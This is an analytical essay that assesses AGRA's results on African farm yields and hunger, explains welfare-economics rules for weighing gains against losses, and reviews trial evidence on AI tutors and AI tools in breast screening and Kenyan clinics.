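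| Country | Comparison | Estimated effect on maize | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Districts | +60% | Yes |
| Kenya | Districts | +31% | No |
| Tanzania | Districts | +70% | No |
| Ghana | Districts | +8% | No |
| Ghana | Farmers | +6% | No |
| Nigeria | Farmers | +14% | Yes |
| Burkina Faso | Farmers | −11% | No |

The estimates for Kenya and Tanzania are large but very uncertain, so they are weak evidence either way. In Ghana, national maize yields did rise after 2017, when the government launched a subsidy scheme that AGRA had helped design. Neither comparison could detect this rise, because the scheme also reached farmers outside AGRA's districts. The evaluators credit AGRA with part of it, though a national trend is much weaker evidence than a comparison of districts.

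Under AGRA's programme, more farmers got advice, and the nearest shop selling farm inputs was closer. But the programme raised the use of improved seed or fertiliser on only two of the eight measures that Blair and colleagues tested. Maize sales rose only in Burkina Faso. The farmers whose yields improved tended to be younger, male and better off. AGRA had reached over 10 million farmers but had not met its goal of higher incomes and better food security for 9 million.

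In its reply, AGRA accepted that results for farmers were mixed and said this was expected. It cited drought, locusts, fall armyworm caterpillars, COVID-19 and the time farmers take to adopt new methods. It also credited its village advisers with yield increases ranging from 6 percent in Ghana to 70 percent in Tanzania. Both figures match estimates in the table that the evaluators could not distinguish from zero.

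Turianky and Froeling (2025), in *AGRA Village-Based Advisors Evaluation*, later evaluated the village advisers over a longer period. They surveyed 6,777 farmers in Kenya, Mozambique and Nigeria and compared those the advisers had trained with similar farmers they had not. The trained farmers got no more from each hectare, but they farmed more land and so harvested more. Household income rose strongly in Mozambique and perhaps in Nigeria. The programme therefore helped some families, mostly because they farmed more land, the same pattern Wise found in the national figures. Keener farmers may have been more likely both to seek training and to expand, and matching cannot fully correct for this.

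AGRA has moved closer to its critics' view. In its twenty-year review, released in August 2026, it acknowledges that farmers are not prospering, according to *Africa's Green Revolution failed to deliver promised gains, new assessment finds* (Bega, 2026). Boaz Keizire, who runs the secretariat of a food prize that grew out of the same initiative, summarised the review in *Twenty Years After Kofi Annan's Prophecy, Africa Must Answer One Question* (allAfrica, 2026). He wrote that productivity gains were substantial where AGRA worked, but income gains were partial because farmers got seeds without also getting buyers and credit.

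### Fifty-five million more hungry people

On 28 October 2026, 625 African faith leaders sent the Gates Foundation an open letter demanding reparations for small farmers. They also want the foundation to stop funding AGRA and to support agroecology, which relies more on mixed crops and natural soil fertility than on bought inputs. Sofía Monsalve Suárez, the UN special rapporteur on the right to food, backed them and said that private foundations must be accountable when their projects fail to reduce hunger as intended (Bega, 2026, *Gates Foundation faces reckoning over AGRA*). Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, offered the faith leaders a meeting with his staff. As of 5 December, it was tentatively set for 14 December (Wise, 2026, *Bill Gates's African Miracle That Wasn't*, Jacobin).

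The campaign's main figure is that 55 million more people are hungry in AGRA's 13 countries than when AGRA began. It comes from Wise's paper, which reports that the number of undernourished people rose 58 percent, from 94.6 million to 149.6 million.

But the population of these countries also grew by over 60 percent, from about 440 million in 2005 to about 720 million in 2023, according to UN estimates. Roughly 21 percent were undernourished in both years. If that share had stayed constant, population growth alone would have added about 60 million undernourished people. The figure of 55 million is therefore correct as a count, but it does not show that people became more likely to go hungry.

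The share of people who were hungry fell slightly in most countries, and by more in Ethiopia, Ghana, Rwanda and Zambia, but it rose in Kenya, Mali, Nigeria and Uganda. The number of hungry people grew by 31 percent up to 2018, more slowly than the population, and then by about another fifth in six years, slightly faster than the population. Wise writes in his summary that the number nearly doubled in those six years, but it was the increase since 2006 that nearly doubled. The UN has revised its data since his first paper, so this turn for the worse is less certain than the overall increase.

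None of this rescues AGRA's target. Halving the share would have left about 77 million people undernourished, around half the actual number.

Whether AGRA made hunger better or worse depends on what would have happened without it. Across sub-Saharan Africa the number of undernourished people rose by 60 percent, and Wise's totals imply a rise of about 62 percent in the countries outside AGRA's thirteen. Patel concludes that AGRA's countries gained no measurable advantage. The comparison is crude because the countries outside AGRA include Somalia and South Sudan, where long wars would have caused hunger under any farm policy, and because many of the countries outside AGRA also subsidised fertiliser.

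AGRA was also small, with a budget of about $2 a year for each of the 30 million households it hoped to help. A programme of that size could hardly have halved hunger or pushed 55 million people into it. The government subsidies were large enough to matter, but African governments chose them.

Missing a target is a failure, but it does not by itself make anyone an absolute loser, so the demand for reparations needs other evidence. Some farmers may have lost out. Wise writes that many went into debt to pay for seed and fertiliser, and a family that gave up millet for maize may have lost more in a drought. He does not estimate how many such families exist or how much they lost.

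### Why yields did not double

A shortage of good varieties of millet, sorghum and cassava explains part of the shortfall. But yields of millet and cassava fell, and a lack of new seed would only have kept them from rising. Farmers may have planted maize on their best fields, or moved millet and cassava onto worn-out soil.

Many new varieties of maize were available. AGRA states that its new varieties yield three to five times as much as traditional ones, and that 49 percent of farmers in six countries it studied had adopted improved seed. If those farmers had switched from traditional seed and tripled their harvests, average yields would have roughly doubled. Yields did not double, so the new seeds must have yielded much less in farmers' fields than AGRA states.

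One likely reason is that most African farmers depend on rain, whereas Wise thinks irrigation was probably the most important contributor to the first Green Revolution's harvests. Zambia's farmers used 71 kilograms of fertiliser per hectare, the most in any AGRA country, yet their maize yields rose by only 14 percent. A severe drought in 2024, within the final three years of Wise's data, pulled that figure down. Kenya had a historic drought from 2020 to 2023, but yields of many of its staple crops were already falling.

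Fertiliser that pays for itself near a port may not pay inland. Suppose a kilogram of nitrogen costs $1 and adds 15 kilograms of maize worth 20 cents each, a return of $3. Bad roads might raise the cost of the nitrogen to $1.70 and cut the price the farmer gets for maize to 12 cents. The return would then be $1.80, leaving a profit of 10 cents that one dry year in ten would wipe out. From 2017 AGRA worked in more remote areas to include more small farmers, which made this problem worse.

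Farmers also had trouble borrowing. Blair and colleagues found that fewer than 5 percent got seed or fertiliser on credit. In Tanzania, some were still waiting for help selling their crops when the grant ended. AGRA built up the supply of seed and advice, but left much of the lending and crop buying to markets that did not exist.

War and insurgency in Ethiopia, northern Nigeria and the Sahel must have reduced some harvests, and the war in Ukraine raised fertiliser prices. But conflict cannot explain poor results in Kenya or Zambia.

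Wise thinks the whole model is mistaken, because subsidies for maize and fertiliser draw farmers away from hardier crops and encourage them to clear land. He contrasts AGRA's countries with Senegal, which halved its number of undernourished people. Its staple yields rose by 73 percent with about half as much fertiliser per hectare, and its biggest gains were in millet, sorghum and root crops. The example is useful, but Wise picked Senegal because it had succeeded, and its farmers expanded their cropland by 74 percent, more than farmers in AGRA's countries did.

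In Malawi, maize yields rose by 80 percent while the land planted with maize grew by only 6 percent. This is close to what AGRA had promised, and it is evidence against the view that the model never works. But the number of undernourished Malawians rose by 61 percent, about as fast as the population, so the extra maize did not reduce the share of people who went hungry.

The evidence suggests that AGRA's package was incomplete rather than useless. AGRA tried to match Asia's results without most of the irrigation, credit and guaranteed purchases that had accompanied the seeds there. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about how the full package would work in Africa. But that package would cost far more, and much of the land has no irrigation water within reach.

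### Carrying a result from Asia to Africa

A result from one place can mislead in another even if the original study was flawless. The simplest correction is to work out the effect separately for each kind of field, and then weight by how common each kind is in the new place:

predicted effect = sum over kinds of field of (share in the new place × effect on that kind)

If new seed raised yields by 40 percent on irrigated fields and 8 percent on rain-fed ones, the average gain would be 24 percent in a region where half the fields were irrigated. In a region where only 5 percent were, it would be 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 8 = 9.6 percent. Someone who applied the first region's average to the second would expect two and a half times the actual gain.

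Even the corrected figure depends on the assumption that a rain-fed field in Zambia responds like one in India. The Zambian field may respond differently if its soil is poorer or the nearest buyer is a day's drive away. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but the first study may not include any field with the combination of conditions that matters in the new location.

The same caution applies to the most hopeful estimate for Africa. Gordon McCord, who worked on the 37-country study of infant deaths, which the Gates Foundation helped fund, told UC San Diego that infant mortality in sub-Saharan Africa would improve by 31 percent if the Green Revolution spread there as it had in South Asia. His estimate assumes that the seeds would spread, which AGRA struggled to achieve. It also assumes that they would save infants in Africa at the rate found across the whole sample,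 although the study's separate estimate for African infants was small and uncertain.

A benefit that large can justify an attempt that will probably fail. Nearly two million infants die each year in sub-Saharan Africa, and 31 percent of that is about 600,000. If a better programme had a one-in-ten chance of preventing that many deaths, it would save an expected 60,000 lives a year. The true figure is probably lower, because infant mortality has fallen since the period McCord studied and the remaining deaths may depend less on food. But McCord and his colleagues also point out that funding for cereal breeding in the region has declined for decades, and research on crops suited to dry African fields would cost little compared with the subsidies governments already pay.

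## How to weigh lives saved against losses borne by others

A better programme in Zambia might keep some infants alive but leave some of their neighbours poorer. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for combining such gains and losses into one overall judgement.

An invented village shows how much the rules can differ. Ten landowners each earn 2,000 rupees a year and sixty labourers each earn 500. Then a new seed and a threshing machine arrive. Compared with what they would otherwise have earned, each landowner gains 300 rupees a year and each labourer loses 20. The simplest rule is to add up the money. The landowners gain 3,000 rupees and the labourers lose 1,200, so the village gains 1,800.

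### Compensation that nobody has to pay

In the 1930s, many economists denied that anyone could compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. If no comparison was possible, economists had no scientific grounds for recommending a policy that hurt anybody, and almost every policy hurts somebody.

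Nicholas Kaldor proposed a way round this in the same year. His example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread but harmed landowners. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, quotes his argument that an economist need only show that the rest of the community could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Kaldor considered it a political question whether the landowners should actually be compensated. Hicks adopted the same rule, which economists now call the compensation test.

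The seed passes this test in the village. If each landowner gave up 120 rupees, the resulting 1,200 would repay every labourer in full, and the landowners would still be 180 rupees ahead. But the seed passes even if the landowners pay the labourers nothing.

In 2000, the economist Amartya Sen called tests of whether the winners could compensate the losers "either redundant or unconvincing". If the landowners compensate the labourers, nobody has lost, and we can approve of the result without the test. If they don't, the labourers are still worse off, even though the landowners could have paid them.

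Hicks knew that the winners from economic change rarely compensate the losers. He wrote that economic progress "has accumulated a roll of victims", and he urged economists to consider every reform together with some way of compensating those it harmed. But he did not think losers always deserve compensation. In a footnote, he suggested that people ought to allow for the risk of change, and that this argument against compensation was probably decisive for inventions. It is harsh to expect such foresight of an Indian farm labourer in 1965, who had no savings, could not insure himself against losing work to threshing machines and had probably never heard of dwarf wheat.

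A better defence of the test is that if a country accepts every change that passes it, most people will gain often enough to come out ahead over many changes. This may be true of people who gain from some of the changes, but if the landless lose from every one, their losses add up.

Hicks also pointed out that paying compensation can itself reduce output. The village's landowners could pay at most 3,000 rupees without ending up worse off than before, and the labourers would need to receive 1,200. If administration, bribes and evasion used up more than 60 percent of the payment, less than 1,200 would reach the labourers even if the landowners paid the full 3,000. The seed would still pass a test that left out these costs.

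The test can also give contradictory results. In a 1941 example described by Feldman, the economist Tibor Scitovsky imagined a policy that increases the supply of one good and reduces that of another. The winners could compensate the losers, but those who would gain from reversing the policy could also compensate those who would lose. Both the policy and its reversal therefore pass the test, so each situation counts as better than the other. This problem could arise in the parts of India where farmers grew more wheat and rice but fewer pulses. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails.

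### Counting a poor person's rupee for more

Hicks rejected weighting people's gains because he saw no reason to choose one set of weights over another. But he acknowledged that adding up money also uses a set of weights, in which everyone's rupee counts the same.

A distributional weight is a multiplier that counts a unit of money for more when it goes to a poorer person. The usual formula is:

weight = (reference income / person's income)^e

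The exponent e measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. With e = 1, the weight is inversely proportional to income. If the reference income is 1,000 rupees, a landowner with an income of 2,000 rupees gets a weight of 0.5, and a labourer with an income of 500 rupees gets a weight of 2.

| | Number | Change for each | Plain total | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
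| Landowners | 10 | +300 | +3,000 | 0.5 | +1,500 |
| Labourers | 60 | −20 | −1,200 | 2 | −2,400 |
| Village | 70 | | +1,800 | | −900 |

The village's weighted total is now a loss of 900. If the landowners transfer 1,200 rupees to the labourers, the weighted total becomes 10 × 180 × 0.5 = +900. The best choice is therefore to adopt the seed and compensate the labourers, and the worst is to adopt it and leave them poorer. Many economists would leave redistribution to the tax system and judge the seed by the unweighted total. That is reasonable where the government will actually tax the landowners and help the labourers.

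The exponent matters most when the result is close. In this village, any exponent above about 0.66 gives a negative total. If each labourer lost only 10 rupees, the total would be +300 with an exponent of 1 but about −260 with an exponent of 1.3. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists values from 1.0 to 1.5 as plausible, so reasonable people could disagree about whether the total is positive in that second case.

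Britain has the most established official weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's manual for appraising public spending, sets the reference income at the national median and the exponent at 1.3. Officials who use weights must show the unweighted results as well.

The German Environment Agency's *Handbook on Environmental Value Factors* (2026) recommends giving climate damage more weight in poorer countries. A euro of damage counts ten times as much in a country with a tenth of the average income. The agency argues that weights would be unnecessary if polluters immediately compensated the people they harmed. Since they don't, it wants its estimates to reflect what the damage does to people's lives. This is a good answer to economists who would leave redistribution to taxes, because no government taxes Germans to repay farmers in Bangladesh for a particular tonne of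 carbon.

The White House budget office recommended distributional weights in November 2023 and withdrew the guidance in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The first weighted analysis in the Federal Register appeared in 2024, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025). *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights* notes that the World Bank also used weights for a time.

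Officials often ignore weights even where the guidance encourages them. In *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?*, Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu (2026) examined 907 American, British and EU analyses of proposed policies from 2016 to 2020. Only five used weights, all of them British and mainly concerned with transfers of income between rich and poor. The sample leaves out most public spending, which is the Green Book's main subject, so British officials may use weights more often than this suggests.

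### Putting a price on a death averted

The village calculation leaves out any infants whom better harvests keep alive. To include them, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, divided by the size of that reduction. Suppose each of 1,000 labourers would pay 50 rupees to cut the risk of dying this year by 1 in 1,000. Together they would pay 50,000 rupees to avert one expected death, so the value of a statistical life among them is 50,000 rupees, though this doesn't mean that any of them would agree to die for that sum.

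A landowner with four times the income might pay 200 rupees for the same reduction, which implies a value of 200,000 rupees for the landowner's life. An official who used these figures would treat saving one landowner as equal to saving four labourers. The labourers may want to live just as much, but they have less money to pay for safety.

Governments can avoid this by using one value for everybody. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights* objects that a single value can force people to spend more on reducing risk than they want to. If the government taxed each labourer 200 rupees for protection he valued at 50, he might well prefer to keep the money for food. The objection is much weaker when somebody else pays, as American foundations did for the first new seeds.

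Weights offer another solution. With the village's weights, a labourer's life counts as 50,000 × 2 = 100,000 and a landowner's as 200,000 × 0.5 = 100,000. These are equal only because the value of a statistical life rises exactly in proportion to income. The German Environment Agency assumes that when income rises by 1 percent, people pay only about 0.85 percent more to avoid pain and suffering. If the same were true of the risk of death, a labourer's life would count for about 23 percent more than a landowner's. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* criticises the American weights on similar grounds, arguing they would lead to unequal protection. It seems simpler to use the same value for every life and weight only the money.

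Even a small effect on deaths can outweigh the village's losses. If we value a life at 100,000 weighted rupees, preventing one death every 111 years would offset the weighted loss of 900 rupees a year. A village of this size might have 15 births a year. If the seed cut infant mortality by one percentage point, it would prevent a death about every seven years, worth 15,000 weighted rupees a year. The verdict therefore depends much more on how many infants survive than on whether we weight the money.

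The calculation also depends on the price of a life, which economists infer from what adults pay to reduce small risks. Infants cannot pay for anything, so their price reflects what their parents can afford. The calculation also assumes that a benefit to one person can fully make up for a loss to another, an assumption Hansson calls contentious in *Cost–Benefit Analysis*.

### Can many small losses outweigh a death?

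If we add up losses, enough small ones will outweigh a death. At the village's prices, losses of 20 rupees each to 2,500 labourers outweigh the death of one child. Many people think that no number of such losses could outweigh a child's death.

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argued that losses to different people do not add up to a larger loss, because nobody suffers the total. Many people's mild headaches, for example, do not add up to anyone having a migraine. He took the same view of deaths. In his best-known example, a drug can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. He would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance.

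If Taurek is right, the fact that a seed saved a million infants and killed a thousand others would not by itself be a reason to introduce it. Few people can accept this. *Don't Count on Taurek* (2014) points out that even many philosophers who object to simply adding up benefits think he went too far.

T. M. Scanlon defended a more moderate view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagined a technician trapped in a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. We can rescue him immediately only by interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thought we should do so however many people are watching, because no viewer has nearly as strong a complaint as the technician. He would compare complaints one person at a time instead of adding them up. But when the complaints are equally serious, he thought we should save the larger number. He reasoned that if one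 life balances another, a second life on one side must decide the matter, or it would count for nothing.

Under Scanlon's approach, a child's death outweighs any number of 20-rupee losses, provided those losses are small to the people who bear them. But for a family close to hunger, losing 20 rupees might lead to a child's death.

The same reasoning can count against the new seeds. Fertiliser in the water probably killed some infants, while cheaper grain saved many families a few rupees each. Scanlon could not justify the deaths by pointing to those savings, but he could point to the larger number of infants the harvests saved. Some people would still object that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

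Defenders of aggregation argue that we trade lives for small benefits all the time. The philosopher Alastair Norcross gave the example of speed limits. A lower limit would save lives, but most people oppose one because it would make millions of journeys slightly longer. He also gave an argument that moves in small steps. Suppose one death is less bad than a thousand people each losing both legs, which is less bad than a million people each losing a hand, and so on down to mild headaches. Anyone who accepts every step has to accept that enough headaches are worse than a death, and it is hard to find a step to reject that isn't arbitrary.

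The speed-limit example is less convincing than the argument by steps. Most drivers bear some of the extra risk and also get home sooner, so each can accept the trade for himself. A labourer without young children who loses work to a threshing machine gets nothing in return except perhaps cheaper food.

### When the losers are the poorest

The losers' poverty makes no difference to the compensation test. Weights do reflect it, but applying one weight to a whole group can hide the worst losses. Suppose nine labouring families on 500 rupees each gain 20, and a tenth family on 250 loses 100. As a group they gain 80 rupees, which counts as +160 with a weight of 2. If we instead weight each family separately, using 2 for the nine and 4 for the tenth, the gains count as 360 and the loss as 400, so the total is −40. Scanlon would also side with the tenth family if money were all that was at stake,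 because its complaint is much stronger than any of the others'.

Measuring losses this finely is difficult. Batley (2026), in *Distribution Incidence Research*, studied the problem for the British transport department and could not establish how much of the benefit of better transport passes from travellers to others through rents, wages and prices. Economists face the same difficulty with new seeds.

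The poorest people who lose money may also be those whose children are most likely to be saved, since infant mortality fell more among farm labourers than among other families. Suppose a family that loses 20 rupees a year has a baby every five years, and the seed cuts each baby's risk of dying by one percentage point. If the family values averting a death at 50,000 rupees, the reduction is worth 500 rupees per birth, or 100 a year. The family then gains overall, and we don't have to compare it with anyone else to see this. An elderly labourer who also loses 20 rupees a year gets no such benefit.

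### When the losers are not yet born

A Punjabi farmer born in 2030 cannot ask today's farmers to pay for the water they are pumping, though in principle they could set money aside for him. At a return of 3.5 percent a year after inflation, 356 rupees invested now would cover a loss of 1,000 rupees in thirty years. Economists use such calculations to discount later losses, but the German Environment Agency points out that nobody can guarantee that the returns will reach the people who bear the losses.

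Some economists also give less weight to people's welfare because they live later. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, welfare in sixty years counts 55 percent as much as welfare today. The agency values the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 at 990 euros without this adjustment and 345 euros with it. Someone's birth date, like their village, does not seem to be a reason in itself to give their welfare less weight.

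Distributional weights provide a better reason to discount, because later generations will probably be richer. But if the aquifer runs dry and the farmer is poorer than his grandparents, the same reasoning makes his loss count for more. The British rules are also inconsistent, because HM Treasury uses an exponent of 1.3 to compare people living now and 1.0 to compare generations. Someone with twice the reference income therefore gets a weight of 0.41 if he is alive today and 0.5 if he is born later, before any other discounting.

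Scanlon's approach lets us give the future farmer's complaint the same standing as anyone else's, but it is unclear whether he has one. The new seeds changed people's incomes, marriages and the timing of births, so most people born in Punjab in 2030 would never have existed without them. These people cannot be worse off than they would otherwise have been, so none of them is an absolute loser. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

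Few people think that emptying an aquifer is excused because the farmer who later needs the water would never have been conceived without the new seeds. A common response is to compare the lives of the people who are born with the lives of the different people who would have been born instead. Anyone who rejects this comparison and dismisses the farmer's loss also has to discount most of the infants saved, because after the first few years most of them would never have been conceived without the seeds either.

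### When the same person gains and loses

Better harvests might save a boy from dying in infancy, and the change in diet might give him diabetes at fifty. If the disease shortens his life from 60 years to 54, he still lives 54 years instead of dying as an infant. This outcome is acceptable under all the rules, except perhaps if we count the money that others lost.

Most of the extra diabetics, though, would have survived without the seeds. The earlier rough estimate was 2 infants saved and 10 to 20 extra cases of diabetes per 1,000 births, so at most 2 of those cases could be among the infants saved.

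We can bring these people into the same calculation by asking what each child would choose before birth, without knowing what would happen to it. A 2-in-1,000 chance of gaining sixty years is an average gain of 44 days, while a 10-to-20-in-1,000 chance of losing six years is an average loss of 22 to 44 days. The gamble is therefore favourable or, at worst, neutral, and the diabetes estimate is probably too high. But a man from a prosperous family, who was never in much danger as an infant, could fairly say that the odds were worse for him.

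Discounting future years of life favours the seeds, because the diabetes comes late in life. HM Treasury discounts effects on life and health at 1.5 percent a year. At that rate, a sixty-year life counts as about 39 years, and the loss of its last six years counts as about 2.5. Ten cases of diabetes for each infant saved would then count as a loss of about 25 years, compared with 60 before discounting.

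Scanlon's approach would favour the infant, whose complaint is the most serious. Some philosophers, including Jeff McMahan, think death is a smaller loss for a newborn than for a young adult, because a newborn has little psychological connection to the life ahead. If they are right, the adult's illness should count for relatively more, though only a very large adjustment would make diabetes at fifty as bad as dying in the first month.

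### People who were never born

Gollin and colleagues estimate, with some uncertainty, that delaying the Green Revolution by ten years would have led to larger families and left the developing world with 223 million more people. The highest estimate of infant deaths averted is six million a year, so the delay would have caused at most about 60 million more infant deaths. If never being conceived were as great a loss as dying in infancy, the delay would have been better.

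The compensation test and distributional weights give no value to people who never exist, since they have no income to lose and nobody could compensate them. Philosophers who think we should maximise total happiness cannot ignore them as easily, because every additional happy life increases the total. Parfit showed that this view implies a conclusion he called repugnant, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one in which everyone lives very well.

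Most people do not think that a couple who choose to have two children instead of four have harmed anyone.

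## How to measure the benefits of AI

We need to know how large the gains are, whichever rule we use to weigh them against losses. People who argue about AI often quote numbers that measure something else, such as a chatbot's score on a medical exam. A chatbot that scores well saves nobody if doctors don't consult it, or if their patients would have recovered anyway.

Similarly, IR8's yields in trials were a poor guide to what most farmers gained from it. To judge either rice or AI, we need to keep four measures apart:

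| What we measure | New rice | An AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| What the technology can do | Yield on a research plot | What volunteers learn in a test |
| How widely people use it | Share of rice land under new seed | Share of pupils who talk to it |
| What changes for its users | A farmer's income | A pupil's score in an exam without AI |
| What changes for a population | National income, infant deaths | What all of a country's pupils know |

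Simple arithmetic connects use to the effect on a population:

average change = (share who use it × average change for users) + (share who don't × average change for non-users)

If 20 percent of pupils use a tutor that raises their scores by 0.3 standard deviations, the national average rises by 0.06 standard deviations, provided nobody else's scores change. For comparison, a gain of about 0.26 moves a pupil from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile.

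Advocates tend to cite what AI can do and how many people it reaches. For example, OECD's *AI for inclusive and resilient agri-food systems* mentions AI-guided sprayers that can cut pesticide use by up to 30 percent without lowering yields. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* describes the number of farmers who received a forecast as "real-world impact". Critics more often cite low use and disappointing trials. Their evidence is usually closer to measuring actual benefits, but they sometimes generalize from a single trial to a whole country.

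### AI tutors

*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Students gained about as much from AI tutors as from human tutors. The researchers counted gains as equivalent if they differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, so one kind of tutor could still have been somewhat better.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone that covered 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes and randomly assigned half the classes to use Gemini as a tutor. For eight weeks, pupils in those classes spent half their lessons working in pairs with Gemini on a topic their teacher had introduced. Pupils can ignore an AI tutor, but these pupils mostly used it. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than those of the other classes, with a 95 percent interval of 0.03 to 0.49.

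Google DeepMind announced the result in June 2026. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* presents the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That conversion implies that pupils in poorer countries usually gain only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations in a year. The same conversion, applied across the trial's margin of error, gives a gain of from about two months to three years.

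The other classes kept their ordinary lessons, so the gain includes the effects of the devices and pair work as well as the AI. Stronger pupils also gained more. By the trial's estimates, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and one who started the same distance below gained about 0.06.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found much smaller gains in Tennessee. Over two school years, they randomly assigned grades within 18 middle schools to practise maths on Khan Academy, a website with an AI tutor called Khanmigo that gives hints instead of answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other software. The Khan Academy pupils gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what earlier research would predict for the website without AI. The typical pupil messaged the tutor on only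 a third of practice days. The programme costs about $15 per pupil per year, so it may still be good value, but the gains may come from the maths practice rather than the AI tutor.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, focuses on a higher figure from the same trial, 0.14, which is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. This is a reasonable estimate for a pupil who takes part all year, but many won't, so a school district deciding whether to adopt the programme needs the lower figure.

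Results for keen users are even less reliable when the study did not assign pupils at random. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that Arizona pupils who solved at least two problems a week with an AI maths tutor scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less. Those pupils may have liked maths more. Many pupils also never start. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports trials in which nearly half of the children assigned to use an AI reading platform on their own never used it, although their schools had set aside time for it.

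*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, released by Liu, Sweet and colleagues in October 2026, describes an experiment at the University of Maryland that randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer students a course chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those with the chatbot. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with the chatbot, though this result is less certain.

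The chatbot itself seems unlikely to have caused this drop in grades. Only about 15 percent of the students who had access ever used it, and about 40 percent of those users had a single session (Bartanen 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*). If the users accounted for the whole drop, their grades must have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15), enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 percent. Perhaps the official chatbot changed how instructors taught, or encouraged students to use other AI for their coursework. With so few instructors, chance differences in how strictly they marked could also explain much of the gap.

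A larger trial found the opposite. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), Li, Bray and colleagues invited instructors to design their own AI tools, such as practice tutors and simulated clients for students to interview. Randomly chosen classes got the tools a term before the others. The researchers compared scores on exams taken without AI, such as supervised written exams, with scores from earlier years. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations with every class weighted equally, or 0.32 with every student weighted equally. Both estimates are only just distinguishable from zero. A university that gave every instructor the same chatbot might not get this result.

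None of these trials shows how AI has affected learning across a population. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) comes closer by comparing grades across a university before and after ChatGPT's release. The effects it finds are small and depend on how long the pandemic's influence on grades lasted. But grades are a poor measure of learning. AI can do a student's homework, and instructors can respond by marking harder, so learning could rise or fall while grades stay the same.

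### Breast screening in Sweden and clinics in Kenya

The largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening, MASAI, involved more than 105,000 Swedish women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI marked suspicious areas and sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the trial's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

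Researchers testing AI-supported mammography screening counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported this as a 12 percent reduction. But the difference was only 11 women, 82 against 93, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The trial aimed to show that screening with AI would produce at most 20 percent more interval cancers, and the top of that interval is just within the limit.

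The clearest benefit was to radiologists, whose reading work fell by 44 percent. It is harder to tell whether the women benefited. Radiologists with AI found 338 cancers at screening, 76 more than the 262 found without it, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the AI group over the next two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have been diagnosed later, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have caused trouble, and finding those harms women by exposing them to needless treatment.

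Gommers and colleagues did not report deaths as an outcome. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) praises the trial but describes lower mortality only as a potential result.

The trial at Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, recorded far too few deaths to compare death rates with and without AI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors, to work with or without an AI that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Six of the roughly 9,700 patients died. One of the researchers told Michigan Public, in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), that a trial would need about 139,000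 people to detect a meaningful difference in how patients fared. Researchers could detect the new seeds' effect on infant deaths because they had records of hundreds of thousands of children born in places where infants often died.

The Penda trial's main outcome was treatment failure within two weeks, such as symptoms that did not clear up. This happened to 102 patients with AI (2.2 percent) and 94 without (2.0 percent). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Michigan Public reported the 23 percent without mentioning that the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI.

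An independent panel judged that officers with AI made better diagnoses and treatment plans. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), an earlier study at Penda, found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Converting such figures into lives saved would be a mistake, because most people who visit a clinic with a cough recover even if the diagnosis is wrong. Officers also don't always take the AI's advice. In 1,000 of the most serious alerts, they followed it fully in about 20 percent and ignored it in 23 percent.

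The tool may be worth using even if it saves few lives. It cost about 4 cents per patient, and officers with the tool spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics.

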